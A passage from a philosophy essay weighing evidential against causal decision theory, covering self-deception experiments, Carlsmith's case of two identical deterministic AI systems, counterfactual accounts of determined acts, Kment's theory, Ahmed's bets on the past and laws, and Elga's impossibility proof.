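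### Charge 3: wishful thinking

Suppose someone offers the agent a pill that would make her believe everything is fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend taking it just to get good news, because EDT ranks acts by her present credences, and the probability that things are fantastic, given that she takes the pill, is no higher than it was before. (The pill might make her feel good, but that would be a real effect, and CDT would count it too.) Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed distinguishes several senses in which a theory could favour ostriches, and that he prefers to reserve the word for a theory that recommends manipulating one's own beliefs directly, as with the pill. They agree with him that EDT doesn't recommend this.

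People do sometimes act for the sake of good signs, though. Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984) tested whether people choose actions that are signs of good outcomes but don't cause them. In the first experiment, 38 undergraduates held a forearm in circulating cold water, exercised, and then put the forearm in again. According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), the students thought the study was about the psychological and medical aspects of athletics. Some learned that people with a long life expectancy tolerate cold water better after exercise, and others learned that such people tolerate it worse. On the second trial, the students' tolerance changed in the direction they had learned to associate with a long and healthy life. Exercise alone can't explain this, because the favourable direction differed between the two groups.

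The economist Arad groups the result with lucky charms, as an illusion about what one's actions can do, which would make it an instance of charge 1. It could also be self-deception, or a willingness to suffer for a good sign without any illusion, and we can't tell which from the change in tolerance.

EDT would recommend keeping the arm in the water only if doing so were still evidence of a long-lived heart once the student knew why she was doing it. Suppose that half of all people have the long-lived kind of heart, and that among people who have never heard of the test, 80% of those whose tolerance rises after exercise have it. A student hears this and forces herself to hold on longer in the second trial. If students with either kind of heart would do the same on hearing it, her extra seconds are no evidence about her heart, and her credence should stay at 50%. Holding on then has a lower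 expected value than letting go because it hurts, so EDT recommends taking her arm out. She can reach the 80% figure only by overlooking why she held on. If the correlation survived even among people who knew their own motives, EDT might recommend bearing the pain, and the case would be like the smoking lesion, a much-discussed example in which a hidden condition causes both smoking and cancer. But then she would be right about the evidence rather than deceiving herself, and a critic would have to rely on charge 2 instead.

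A later paper, *Self-deception requires vagueness* (Sloman 2010), suggests how people manage to overlook their own motives. Sloman distinguishes intervening from observing. If I push a barometer's needle towards "fair", I shouldn't treat the reading as a forecast. On this account, people deceive themselves when they intervene but choose to view what they did as an observation. In four experiments, the experimenters told participants to track dots as fast as they could, and said that speed indicated either above-average or below-average intelligence. Participants deceived themselves only when the feedback on their performance was vague, not when it gave precise values. These experiments don't directly replicate the earlier cold-water experiment, because the task was different, but they make its result easier to understand.

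They also give critics of EDT an argument. An agent who follows EDT conditions on her own act much as she would on an observation, so perhaps she does as a policy what Sloman's participants did without admitting it to themselves. I don't think this argument works. The participants needed vagueness because they had to lose track of the fact that they were intervening. An agent who follows EDT conditions on everything she knows, and if she knows that she sped up in order to look clever, her speed is little evidence of her intelligence.

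Self-deception may not require a deceiver. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, lists Quattrone and Tversky among the researchers who model it on deceiving another person. That model creates a puzzle, because the same person would seemingly have to know the truth as deceiver and not know it as victim. Mele rejects this model and treats self-deception as bias, some sources of which people can partly control.

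Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment is closer to Newcomb's problem. They gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Under one theory, a student could think of her own vote as a sign that like-minded people would vote too. Students who read this theory were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same causal impact under both theories.

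If like-minded people tend to decide alike, a student's decision to vote is evidence about what the others will do, even if she doesn't deceive herself about why she made it. Ahmed has argued that EDT can make it rational to vote in a national election, and the political scientist Robert Grafstein proposed in 1991 that the theory describes actual turnout quite well. But Quattrone and Tversky say the favourable theory would let students imagine that they could induce others to vote. Students who imagined this had a false causal belief, and we can't tell them apart from students who simply weighed the evidence by what they said about voting.

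Shafir and Tversky found that people cooperated more often in a prisoner's dilemma when they didn't know what their opponent had done than when they did. This is an example of what they call a disjunction effect, in which someone prefers one option if she knows an event has happened, and also if she knows it hasn't, but switches to the other option when she doesn't know. They interpret Newcomb's problem the same way, as a case in which people fail to reason from the consequences of their acts.

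The pattern breaks Savage's sure-thing principle, an axiom of the standard theory of choice, which says that a preference that holds both if A occurred and if it didn't should also hold when one doesn't know. But an agent who follows EDT can show the same pattern without failing to think anything through. Take the two prisoners from earlier, and suppose again that one is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does:

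| What she knows about her partner | Her sentence if she stays silent | Her sentence if she confesses |
|---|---|---|
| The partner stays silent | 1 year | 0 years |
| The partner confesses | 8 years | 5 years |
| Nothing, but an 80% chance of a match | 2.4 years (expected) | 4 years (expected) |

EDT recommends confessing in the first two rows and silence in the third, because her own act can be evidence of what her partner did only while she doesn't know it. With these prison terms, silence is better whenever the chance that the two prisoners act alike is above two-thirds, which is a lot to assume about a stranger but not about someone very like oneself.

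So the laboratory result has at least three possible explanations. The participants may have been treating their own choice as evidence, as EDT requires. They may have been thinking quasi-magically. Or they may not have thought much about the consequences at all. A companion paper, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, offers an explanation closer to the third. It suggests that someone can have one good reason for an option if an event happened and a different good reason if it didn't, and so lack any clear reason while she is unsure.

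Even if we knew which explanation was right, we wouldn't know whether one-boxing is rational. Stanovich and West (1999) review how often people depart from standards that theorists consider correct, for example by violating the axioms of utility theory, misjudging probabilities and ignoring basic principles of logic. So the fact that many people do something is only weak evidence that it is rational, and it isn't evidence that it is irrational. To classify cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as an error, a psychologist needs a standard of correct choice. If her standard is that one should consider only what one's act would cause, she has assumed CDT before running the experiment.

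### Charge 4: freedom over a fixed history

The last charge resembles the consequence argument about free will, which Peter van Inwagen made famous. If determinism is true, the laws and the remote past together entail everything I do. I have no choice about either, so I have no choice about what I do. Someone who says I do have a choice seems to be giving me power over the past or the laws, which nobody has.

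An agent who follows EDT prefers one-boxing because the pasts that go with it are better, but only one past happened. To choose between the histories, she would have to be able to decide which past had happened. EDT may seem to accept this absurd consequence and rely on it.

Part of this objection applies to everyone who deliberates in a deterministic world. A student who wonders whether to study, and thinks only about the effects, is also considering two acts when only one is consistent with the actual past and laws. If that makes her deliberation an illusion, CDT has the same problem as EDT. A compatibilist can accept that both the student and the one-boxer choose freely.

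Saying that the past is fixed isn't enough for the critic either. In one sense, the future may be just as fixed, since there may already be a fact about whether the student will pass. We don't conclude that studying is pointless, because studying helps her pass. The past is different because nothing she does now helped bring it about. This difference is causal, so a critic who relies on it is already close to making charge 2.

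Even if a compatibilist grants that the agent is free to take one box and free to take two, it doesn't follow that she is free to have the box full or free to have it empty. The student needs only the freedom to act, and can ignore the past. But the one-boxer's preference rests on a difference between pasts, so a defender who describes her as choosing among histories needs to explain why freedom over the act brings freedom over the history with it. The problem is less severe without determinism. With a 60% predictor, the complete past may have left both acts possible, in which case the agent doesn't select a past by acting. EDT still tells her to take one box, so charge 2 still applies to her.

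Some defenders accept the word "magic". In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagined two exact copies of a deterministic AI system in identical rooms, far apart. Each can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Neither can cause the other to do anything, but whatever one writes on its whiteboard will appear on the other's too. Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy not to send the million, and he says the case reveals "a kind of magic".

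He accepts something close to charge 4, but not charge 1, since he stipulates that no signal could pass between the rooms in time. Reversing the consequence argument, he reasons that we are free to choose and only one choice fits with the past and the laws, so in some sense we are free to choose the past or the laws. He finds this extremely weird, and offers an account of control meant to make sense of it. He also thinks that CDT makes the more ordinary mistake of giving weight to outcomes that can't occur, in which one copy sends the million and the other doesn't.

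## Does consistency rule out the alternatives that causal decision theory compares?

If CDT gives weight to outcomes that can't occur, as Carlsmith says, the charge of magic may fit CDT better than EDT. His case of two exact copies is a good test because it involves no predictor who pays people for choosing badly, and the agent doesn't need to have committed to anything in advance.

### Two copies and one choice

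Call one of the AI systems the agent and the other the copy. They run the same program from the same starting state on exactly the same inputs, and each cares only about its own money. The agent can send $1,000,000 or keep $1,000, and its payoffs are these:

| | Copy sends | Copy keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sends | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent keeps | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the contents of the opaque box. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that the copy will keep its $1,000. CDT uses that figure for both acts:

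U(send) = 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $0 = $10,000

U(keep) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

CDT therefore recommends keeping the $1,000. But the agent knows that, unless one of the computers malfunctions, the copy will do whatever the agent does. If the agent sends the million, it will get a million, so $10,000 looks like the wrong number.

The problem is that $10,000 isn't the average amount the agent expects to receive if it sends, and $11,000 isn't the average if it keeps. It doesn't matter that $10,000 is missing from the payoff table, because an average need not be a possible outcome. The average roll of a die, for example, is 3.5. A better estimate of what the copy will do wouldn't help. Let p be the agent's credence that the copy sends. CDT's figure for sending matches what the agent expects given that it sends only if p is 1, and its figure for keeping matches what the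 agent expects given that it keeps only if p is 0. CDT uses the same p for both acts, so at least one of its figures is always off.

To show how firm the link is, Carlsmith imagines offering the agent ten million dollars to make the two whiteboards differ. Whether the agent chooses its words on a whim or after the most intricate reasoning it can manage, the same words will appear on the copy's board. Tossing a coin inside the simulation wouldn't help, because the coin would be a shared input and would land the same way for both.

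A defender of EDT can now argue that the agent knows only two outcomes can occur and should ignore the others when choosing. One of the two pays a thousand times as much as the other. The defender can also answer Nozick's argument about a well-informed friend. A friend who had seen the copy keep its money would know that the agent was about to do the same, so advising the agent that keeping pays $1,000 more would be pointless.

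All of this depends on the claim that mismatched outcomes can't occur, which is true if the two systems share a program and inputs and neither malfunctions. But CDT evaluates actions that the agent may not in fact take, and if the agent took such an action, one of those conditions might not hold.

### How to build an alternative to a determined act

Suppose the agent keeps the $1,000, and we ask what would have happened if it had sent the million instead. Its program and inputs led it to keep the money, so something besides the act would have had to be different.

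Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, illustrates the general problem with a blink. Suppose you didn't blink a moment ago. We naturally think that if you had, the distant past and the laws of nature would have been the same. But if determinism is true, the distant past and the laws together entail that you didn't blink. It would follow that if you had blinked, you wouldn't have blinked. Dorr thinks we shouldn't accept this, because we are good at working out what would have happened in simple deterministic worlds. If we know how some dominoes stand, for example, we can tell which ones would ring a bell if they fell.

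Lewis solves this by keeping the past and giving up the laws. On his account, if you had blinked, history would have been exactly the same until a few seconds before. Then a "small miracle", probably somewhere inside your head, would have led to the blink. The miracle is a local exception to an actual law, and everything after it follows the actual laws.

In *Are We Free to Break the Laws?* (1981), Lewis argued that this doesn't give people the astonishing power to break a law of nature. He distinguished that power from the ability to do something such that, if one did it, a law would have been broken, and he claimed only the second. If someone who kept her hand down had raised it instead, a law would have been broken just before she raised it, but raising it would neither have broken a law nor caused the breach. In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited* (2018), Beebee agrees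 that acting freely in a deterministic world doesn't require the ability to perform miracles. But she argues that Lewis's own view of laws doesn't let him rule out that we have this ability, and that he needs a broadly conditional account of abilities to fix the problem.

Dorr keeps the laws and gives up the past. If you had blinked, history would have been different all the way back, though only very slightly until just before the blink. Lewis had doubted that any lawful history could work like this, since little differences tend to grow into bigger ones. Dorr's reply is that in our best deterministic theories, later states of the world depend continuously on earlier ones. Write Φ(x, p) for the state that the laws produce x seconds after an initial state p, and d for a measure of how much two states differ. Then for any finite length of time t and any tolerance ε, however small, there is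 a region of initial states around p in which every p′ satisfies

d(Φ(x, p′), Φ(x, p)) < ε for all x from 0 to t

So there are lawful histories that start differently and stay as close as we like to the actual one for as long as we like. Continuity doesn't guarantee that any of these histories ends in a blink, though the sensitivity that worried Lewis makes it more likely that some do. A close match is also good enough for nearly everything we ordinarily say about the past. For example, we can still say that if John had forgotten his breakfast this morning, it would have been the first time in months.

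The third option is to keep both the past and the laws, and accept that the alternative is an impossible world, where the past and the laws entail that you don't blink, and you blink anyway. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, discusses a proposal of this kind from Williamson and Sandgren, who draw on work by Daniel Nolan. Schwarz, who had once suggested something similar, grants in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* that it has drawbacks. One is that it requires rejecting the principle that if a possible act would leave a few particular claims true, then anything those claims entail would be true too. Dorr finds this principle hard to give up.

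Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, also wants to keep both the laws and the initial conditions of the universe. He points out that when we hold fixed whatever is causally independent of a choice, it seems true that choosing differently would have involved no violation of the laws and no difference in the initial conditions. His theory is interventionist, which means roughly that it treats the other choice as if something outside the system had set it. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* is a sceptical discussion of whether this works.

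### Would the copy have acted differently too?

The first three methods have different consequences for the two AI systems:

| What gives way | What the copy does in the history where the agent sends |
|---|---|
| A law, just before the choice | Keeps its $1,000 |
| The past, very slightly | Depends on where the past is different |
| The consistency of the past, the laws and the act | Keeps its $1,000 |

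On Lewis's method, one small breach of the laws of nature inside the agent's computer is enough to make the agent send. Making the copy send too would take a second breach, which supposing that the agent sends doesn't require. In the resulting history, two machines in distant rooms do different things, which isn't a contradiction.

This history could happen without breaking any law of physics, because the copies are programs and computers sometimes fail. If a stray particle flipped a bit in the agent's machine at the right moment, the agent could send while the copy keeps. The history would conflict only with the stipulation that neither machine malfunctions.

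Dorr's method could yield either matching or mismatched acts. If the difference in the past affects the original program before anyone copies it, both systems inherit the difference and both send. But we could also suppose that one particle had always been on a slightly different path and hits the agent's machine just before the choice. That past is very close to the actual one, perhaps closer than one with a different original program, and it leads to a mismatch. Dorr's method yields matching acts only if we insist that the copying and the hardware stay perfect.

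So the complaint that CDT compares inconsistent histories is fair against the third method but not the other two. A causal decision theorist who follows Lewis compares logically consistent histories, and one who follows Dorr compares histories that are also consistent with the actual laws.

The ordinary meaning of "would" probably doesn't settle which method is correct. Dorr borrows an example from Frank Jackson, in which someone stands at a tenth-floor window over a concrete pavement. She can say that if she had jumped, she would have been killed, or that if she had jumped, it would have been because someone had put up a safety net. Either remark is fine in the right conversation, but they can't both be true on one interpretation. Holguín and Teitel, in *On the plurality of counterfactuals*, argue that the whole debate about miracles fails to account for how much the meaning of such sentences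 varies with context, and they also discuss theories of rational decision that rely on these sentences. If we hold fixed that the copying was perfect and that neither machine fails, it is true that if the agent had sent the million, the copy would have sent it too. If we instead hold fixed what the copy did, it is true that the copy would still have kept its money. We still need a reason to use one of these sentences rather than the other when making a decision.

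A causal decision theorist could choose the first sentence, and so recommend sending without becoming an evidentialist. Schwarz would prefer a version of CDT built on Dorr's method to EDT, but he isn't happy with that version. Even if the past would have been better had someone acted differently, her act wouldn't have caused the difference, so he can't see why it should count in the act's favour. The same question arises about the copy's million. Schwarz also reports Ahmed's objection that a theory relying on non-causal dependence doesn't deserve to be called causal.

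### Consistent with the truth, or with what the agent knows?

The defender may reply that faults and miracles are irrelevant, because the agent has to choose in the situation as described, with perfect copying and no malfunctions, where only matching outcomes are consistent.

One of the replies to Carlsmith shows that this is more complicated than it looks. Suppose both systems keep their $1,000, and a visitor later tells the agent that if it had sent the million, the copy would have sent one too. This follows from the premise that they act alike. But we are now also assuming that the program keeps the money when it receives those inputs. Supposing that it received them and sent the million contradicts that assumption, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that the copy would still have kept its money.

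Whether the matching outcomes are consistent depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold fixed everything that is true, including the program, the only consistent outcome is the one that actually happens. If the program keeps the money, the history in which both systems send it is no more possible than the two mismatched ones. This standard therefore rules out EDT's alternative as well as CDT's.

If we hold fixed only what the agent knows, both matching outcomes remain possible, because the agent hasn't yet worked out what its program will do. But then the number of consistent histories depends on the agent's information. There are two for this agent, but an agent that could calculate its own output in advance would find only one.

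Some philosophers accept that no choice remains in the first case. Kment reports that Joyce thinks an agent has no choice if the laws and the past determine her act. Joyce concludes that an agent who thinks her act may be determined should compare her options only on the assumption that it isn't. Kment doubts that such determination rules out choice, because the past could determine an act by determining that the agent makes a genuine decision to perform it. He also points out that it is unclear how to extend Joyce's advice to someone certain that her act is determined, since she would have nothing left to deliberate about.

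The defender can do better by accepting that consistency is relative to what the agent knows. Deliberation covers every option the agent hasn't ruled out. A chess program analyses many moves it will never play, although its code already determines which move it will choose. The analysis is still useful because the program selects its move by comparing the options. Similarly, the agent can't rule out sending or keeping until it has finished deliberating. But it can rule out a mismatch before it starts, because its copy will reach the same choice, whatever that choice is. This gives the defender a principled reason to exclude only the two mismatched outcomes from the four.

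This seems right as an account of which outcomes the agent should think possible. A causal decision theorist can accept it and still ask what sending the million would bring about. Being certain that something won't happen isn't a good reason to ignore what would happen if it did. Drescher's agent, for example, was never going to walk off the cliff, partly because it had worked out that it would fall if it did.

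But the defender has a fair complaint about the formula. In Lewis's version of CDT, V(A & K) is an average over the histories in which the agent does A and hypothesis K is true. If the agent is certain that the copy will match it, the histories in which it sends while the copy keeps have probability zero, so the average is zero divided by zero. To get a value of $0, a causal decision theorist has to read it from the payoff table or construct the missing history using one of the methods above. EDT has a similar gap, since P(w | A) is undefined when the agent is certain that it won't do A.

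The consistency argument therefore shows that if the agent is certain that both systems run the same program on the same inputs without a fault, it should expect exactly $1,000,000 given that it sends and exactly $1,000 given that it keeps. CDT's figures of $10,000 and $11,000 aren't forecasts of this kind. A causal decision theorist can say that they were never meant to be, and that the difference between them is what matters. Keeping adds $1,000 to whatever the copy sends, and the copy's act doesn't depend causally on the agent's. To conclude that the agent should send, we need the further premise that it should rank its acts by what it expects given each one, which is EDT itself.

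### Copies and predictors that make mistakes

Consistency can't explain EDT's recommendation in cases where every mismatch is possible, such as Newcomb's problem with a 90% predictor, who can be wrong about either choice. The recommendation there comes from the conditional probabilities.

Carlsmith extends his conclusion beyond exact copies to versions with small copying errors, some randomness in the surroundings, or a blue hat for one system and a red hat for the other. He thinks the agent should still take the correlation between its choice and the copy's into account, as long as it remains strong. A mismatch is possible in these versions, so his reason has to be that it is unlikely.

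We can replace the exact copy with one that has a probability q of acting differently, whichever act the agent takes. Then

V(send) = (1 − q) × $1,000,000

V(keep) = $1,000 + q × $1,000,000

and sending has the higher value whenever q is below 0.4995. An exact copy is just the case where q is zero, and the recommendation there is the same. Impossibility does seem to affect how convincing the case feels. Carlsmith finds the argument most compelling when the copy's arm moves in lock-step with the agent's, and he admits that the intuition weakens when the correlation holds only for some ways of deciding.

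EDT's advice can even change when the machines stay the same. Suppose each machine independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that reverses the program's choice. At first, the agent thinks its program is equally likely to choose sending or keeping. If the agent sends, the program probably chose to send, and the copy has probably sent too. Sending is worth about $999,800 and keeping about $1,200.

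Now suppose the agent gives only a one-in-a-billion chance that its program chooses to send rather than keep. If the agent sends, the most likely explanation by far is a fault in its own machine. The copy has probably had no such fault and has kept its money. The probability that the copy sends is now about 0.00011 given that the agent sends and about 0.0001 given that the agent keeps. Sending is worth about $110 and keeping about $1,100, so EDT recommends keeping.

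(In the earlier version of Newcomb's problem, the agent's confidence about her own act made no difference to EDT's advice. That was because the predictor was equally reliable given either act, which the copy no longer is.)

This is a version of the cosmic ray problem. Carlsmith counts it as a difficulty for simple formulations of EDT, which can go wrong when an agent starts out very confident about what it will do. It is also a problem for the view that consistency explains why the agent should send. All four histories are consistent with the laws and with the description of the machines, both before and after the change. Only the agent's opinion of its own program has changed, which changes the conditional probabilities and so reverses EDT's recommendation.

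### Kment's attempt to make consistency decide

Kment gives consistency a larger role. In his theory, the agent should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws and the past. He says it is wishful thinking to consider worlds where those facts are different. This is a familiar charge against EDT, but here it applies to CDT, which has the agent consider such worlds whenever it holds the past fixed and lets a law be broken.

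Write ♦A for the assumption that act A is compatible with the unaffected facts, and b for a complete description of what those facts might be. In cases where the act and the unaffected facts together fix an outcome, Kment's formula is

U(A) = Σ_b P(b | ♦A) · u(A, b)

where u(A, b) is the value of the outcome that A and b lead to. This looks like the formulas for EDT and CDT, but the weight on b is its probability given that A is possible. EDT uses the probability of b given that the agent actually does A.

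Suppose an agent is certain that the past and the laws determine whether she takes one box or both. Then one-boxing is compatible with them only if she one-boxes, so conditioning on the possibility of one-boxing is the same as conditioning on one-boxing, and Kment's theory agrees with EDT. If the predictor is 99% reliable, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so on both theories she should take one box. Kment requires the act to be consistent with the facts it doesn't affect, but this still allows the prediction to be wrong.

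If she is instead certain that the past and the laws leave both acts open, she already knows that one-boxing is possible, so P(b | ♦A) equals P(b) and Kment's theory agrees with CDT. If she also starts with even odds on the contents of the box, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. An agent who isn't sure whether her act is determined should use a weighted average of EDT's evaluation assuming it is and CDT's evaluation assuming it isn't.

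Exact copies in a deterministic world should therefore send each other the million. But a defender of EDT can't simply adopt Kment's theory, because it also tells people with undetermined brains to take both boxes, however good the predictor is. Oddly, the theory also keeps the values of taking one box and taking both at $500,000 and $501,000 as the agent becomes convinced that the past gives one of her acts a 99% chance, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. The values jump to $990,000 and $11,000 when she becomes certain that the past completely determines her act.

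Kment answers that the jump follows from two reasonable assumptions: the values depend on the agent's credences about the box, and she should evaluate each act on the assumption that it is possible. Her credences on that assumption jump, so it isn't surprising that the values do too. This explains the jump, but the result is still strange. The agent could hardly tell a brain that is 99.99% determined from one that is fully determined. If she is unsure which kind she has, the weighted average makes the change more gradual, but the advice for the two kinds is still very different. Any theory that relies on consistency is likely to have this problem, because an act either is or isn't compatible with the past, while evidence comes in degrees.

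Kment also has to reject the dominance argument for two-boxing when the agent is certain that her act is determined. He thinks he has independent reason to reject it, because a similar argument leads to bad choices in some bets on the past, including a version of Ahmed's Betting on the Past.

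## Do bets on the past and on the laws favour choosing among histories?

Newcomb's problem is a poor test of EDT, because philosophers disagree about what to do in it. Ahmed has described two other cases in which following CDT seems to be a mistake, and several philosophers who favour taking both boxes agree with him about at least one of them. In both, the agent believes that the laws of nature are deterministic, and she bets on the past in one and on the laws in the other.

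### Betting on the Past

The agent must take one of two bets on a proposition P, which says that the past state of the world determined her to take Bet 2. She is certain that determinism is true and that she can't affect the past. Kment gives these payoffs, and so does McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
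| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

(Other versions differ. One pays $2 where this one pays $1, which changes nothing important. Schwarz describes Bet 2 as a bet against P, but it would then lose $10 whenever determinism held, and EDT would prefer Bet 1.)

Bet 1 is $9 better in each column, so it dominates. If p is the agent's credence in P, CDT's figures are

U(Bet 1) = p × $10 + (1 − p) × (−$1) = $11p − $1

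U(Bet 2) = p × $1 + (1 − p) × (−$10) = $11p − $10

and Bet 1 is worth $9 more whatever p is. But P is true only if she takes Bet 2, and false only if she takes Bet 1. She can never collect the $10 or lose the $10. She will either take Bet 1 and lose $1, or take Bet 2 and win $1. EDT therefore values Bet 1 at −$1 and Bet 2 at $1, and recommends Bet 2.

Kment agrees with Ahmed that she should take Bet 2, because taking Bet 1 is like betting that she is not taking that bet. McNamara has a simpler version with a single bet that the agent can accept or decline. It pays $1 if the past and the laws determine that she accepts, and costs her $1 if they don't, so accepting looks like a guaranteed gain of $1.

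The case seems to fit very well with Ahmed's picture of roads that were separate all along, since neither road has a $10 prize on it. It also avoids a difficulty with the two AI systems, which could act differently if one of the computers failed. Here a stray particle could not produce a mismatch between her choice and what the past determined, because any particle that led her to take Bet 1 would be part of the past that determined her to take it.

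### What exactly is the bet about?

The case is less clear than it looks, because P may not be purely about the past. Schwarz asks what it means for the past to have determined the agent to take Bet 2. It implies that she takes Bet 2 and doesn't do so by chance, and it may mean nothing more. If so, she can make P false by taking Bet 1, so P is under her control and CDT can also recommend Bet 2.

The same problem arises if P says that the past state of the world and the actual laws, whatever they are, together entail that she takes Bet 2. Schwarz compares this with a bet that everything is just as it actually is, which sounds like a bet she can't lose. Suppose she takes it, and then considers what would have happened if she had taken the opposite bet. At least one thing would have been different from how it actually is, so it seems that she would have won the opposite bet too. If that bet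 had the larger prize, CDT would then tell her to bet against a logical truth. The mistake is to confuse a trivial proposition, which is true however things are, with one that describes this world in particular and would have been false if she had done anything differently.

It also matters how the bookmaker finds out who has won. If he infers the past from the bet she took, the payoff depends on her act alone, and she should take Bet 2 on any decision theory.

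The precise version of the case replaces P with a proposition H about the state of the world at some time in the distant past. H doesn't mention the laws or the bets, and ideally it would be a long list of possible arrangements of matter. The agent is nearly certain that a particular deterministic theory, L, is true. She knows that H and L together entail that she takes Bet 2, and that L and not-H together entail that she takes Bet 1. The bets are now on H, with the same payoffs as before. She still controls which bet she takes, but this no longer gives her any obvious control over whether H is true.

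In this version all four cells of the table are logically possible, because she could take Bet 1 when H is true if L were false. EDT's advice now depends on her credence in L, which we can call c. Suppose her choice of bet is no evidence about whether L is true, and no evidence about H if L is false. If L is true, Bet 2 gets her $2 more than Bet 1, and if L is false, Bet 1 gets her $9 more than Bet 2. So

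V(Bet 2) − V(Bet 1) = c × $2 − (1 − c) × $9 = $11c − $9

Bet 2 is better only if c is above 9/11, or about 82%. At 99%, Bet 2 is better by $1.89, while at 80%, Bet 1 is better by $0.20. EDT recommends Bet 2 in the precise version because the agent is confident enough in L, just as it recommends one-boxing when the predictor is reliable enough.

### Betting on the Laws

In Ahmed's second case, the agent bets on L itself. She can take a bet that pays $1 if L is true or one that pays $1 if L is false, and a losing bet pays nothing. Suppose she is 90% confident of L. She knows that she can't affect whether it is true, and her choice of bet is no evidence either way. It seems obvious that she should bet on L. EDT also recommends this bet, because its expected value is $0.90, compared with $0.10 for the bet against L.

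An agent who follows CDT has to consider what would happen if she made each bet. On Lewis's account, if she had bet differently, the past would have been the same and a small miracle would have led to the different bet.

If L is true and she bets on it, she wins. Had she bet against L, the past would still have been one that, given L, leads to her betting on L. So L would have been false, and she would have won that bet too. If L is true and she bets against it, she loses. Had she bet on L, it would have been false for the same reason, and she would have lost that bet too. If L is false and would have been false whichever bet she made, only the bet against L would win.

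| How things are | Betting on L would pay | Betting against L would pay |
|---|---|---|
| L is true, and she bets on it | $1 | $1 |
| L is true, and she bets against it | $0 | $0 |
| L is false | $0 | $1 |

Betting against L does just as well in the first two rows and better in the third. If she thinks she is equally likely to make either bet, whether or not L is true, the first two rows each have a probability of 0.45 and the third has 0.10. The bet on L is then worth $0.45 and the bet against it $0.55. If she becomes more confident that she will bet on L, both figures rise, but the difference stays at $0.10. So under CDT, it seems she should bet against a theory she thinks is 90% likely to be true.

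This case is worse for CDT than Betting on the Past, because the agent is asked whether a theory is true and CDT recommends that she deny what she believes. In Betting on the Past, a causal decision theorist can at least say that choosing Bet 1 follows the familiar advice to take both boxes.

If we follow Dorr and keep the laws while letting the past vary slightly, CDT gives the answers Ahmed wants in both cases. But Kment offers another bet as a problem for this version of CDT. Let S be the state the universe was in at noon yesterday, and let the bets be on the proposition that the laws, together with S, entail that the agent takes Bet 2. The payoffs are the same as in Betting on the Past. Since the proposition specifies the past state, its truth depends only on the laws. On Dorr's method, the laws would have been the same whichever bet she took, so Bet 1 is again $9 better whether the proposition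 is true or false. CDT therefore recommends Bet 1, even though she can only lose by taking it if determinism is true.

Ahmed's case for betting on L has a weakness too. He relies on the principle that if two bets have the same payoffs and the agent can't affect either proposition, she should bet on the likelier one. Kment shows that this principle fails for some bets about the past. Suppose that by raising her arm the agent bets that the past and the laws determine her not to raise it, and that by keeping it down she bets that they don't. If she thinks she probably won't raise it, then according to the principle she should raise it, but she will lose if she does. EDT violates the principle here, so Ahmed can't accept it himself, though he can use it against causal decision theorists who do. Anyone who doesn't accept it has to rely on the intuition that someone who is confident of a theory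 and wants only to speak the truth should say that the theory is true.

### Elga's proof

In *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, Elga (2021) proves that no account of what would have happened can give both of the verdicts that a causal decision theorist is likely to want in these two problems. The proof covers every theory on which the value of an act is the average utility the agent expects on the supposition that she does it. Supposition can be understood in any way that yields a set of probabilities on which the supposed act is certain. These theories include EDT, Gibbard and Harper's theory, and Lewis's.

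Elga considers an agent who can raise her hand or not. She gives a deterministic theory D a probability above one-half. H now says that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900 was one that, given D, leads to her raising her hand. She faces two problems with the same credences but different desires:

- In the first problem, she endorses D by raising her hand and denies it by not raising it. She wants only to endorse truths and deny falsehoods.
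- In the second problem, she gets a large amount M if H is true, and a small amount T if she doesn't raise her hand. With a million for M and a thousand for T, these are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, and raising her hand corresponds to taking one box.

The argument has three premises. "Bet" is the claim that the first problem is possible and that she should always endorse D in it. "Two-box" is the claim that the second problem is possible and that she should always keep her hand down in it, since this gets her T more whether or not H is true. "Suppositional" is the claim that some theory of the kind just described implies both verdicts.

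To show that they can't all be true, Elga writes down the probabilities on each supposition:

| | H and D | H, not D | D, not H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supposing she raises her hand | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing she doesn't | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because D and H together entail that she raises her hand, and D without H entails that she doesn't. We can then reason as follows:

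1. In the first problem, raising her hand endorses a truth with probability a. Keeping it down denies a falsehood with probability d + f. Bet therefore requires a to be greater than d + f.
2. In the second problem, raising her hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. Two-box requires keeping it down to be worth more however large M is and however small T is. This is possible only if a + b is no greater than d.
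3. Since none of these numbers is negative, a ≤ a + b ≤ d ≤ d + f < a. But a can't be less than itself.

Suppose, for example, that the agent's credence in D is 0.9 whether she supposes that she raises her hand or that she doesn't, so she endorses D in the first problem. If she supposes that she raises it, H is at least 0.9 likely, because D and a raised hand together imply H. If she supposes that she doesn't, H can be true only if D is false, so H is at most 0.1 likely. In the second problem, raising her hand is then worth at least $900,000 and keeping it down at most $101,000. These are EDT's figures for Newcomb's problem with a 90% accurate predictor. So if she holds the laws fixed, she has to treat her act much as if it were evidence about the past, even though she was never told to.

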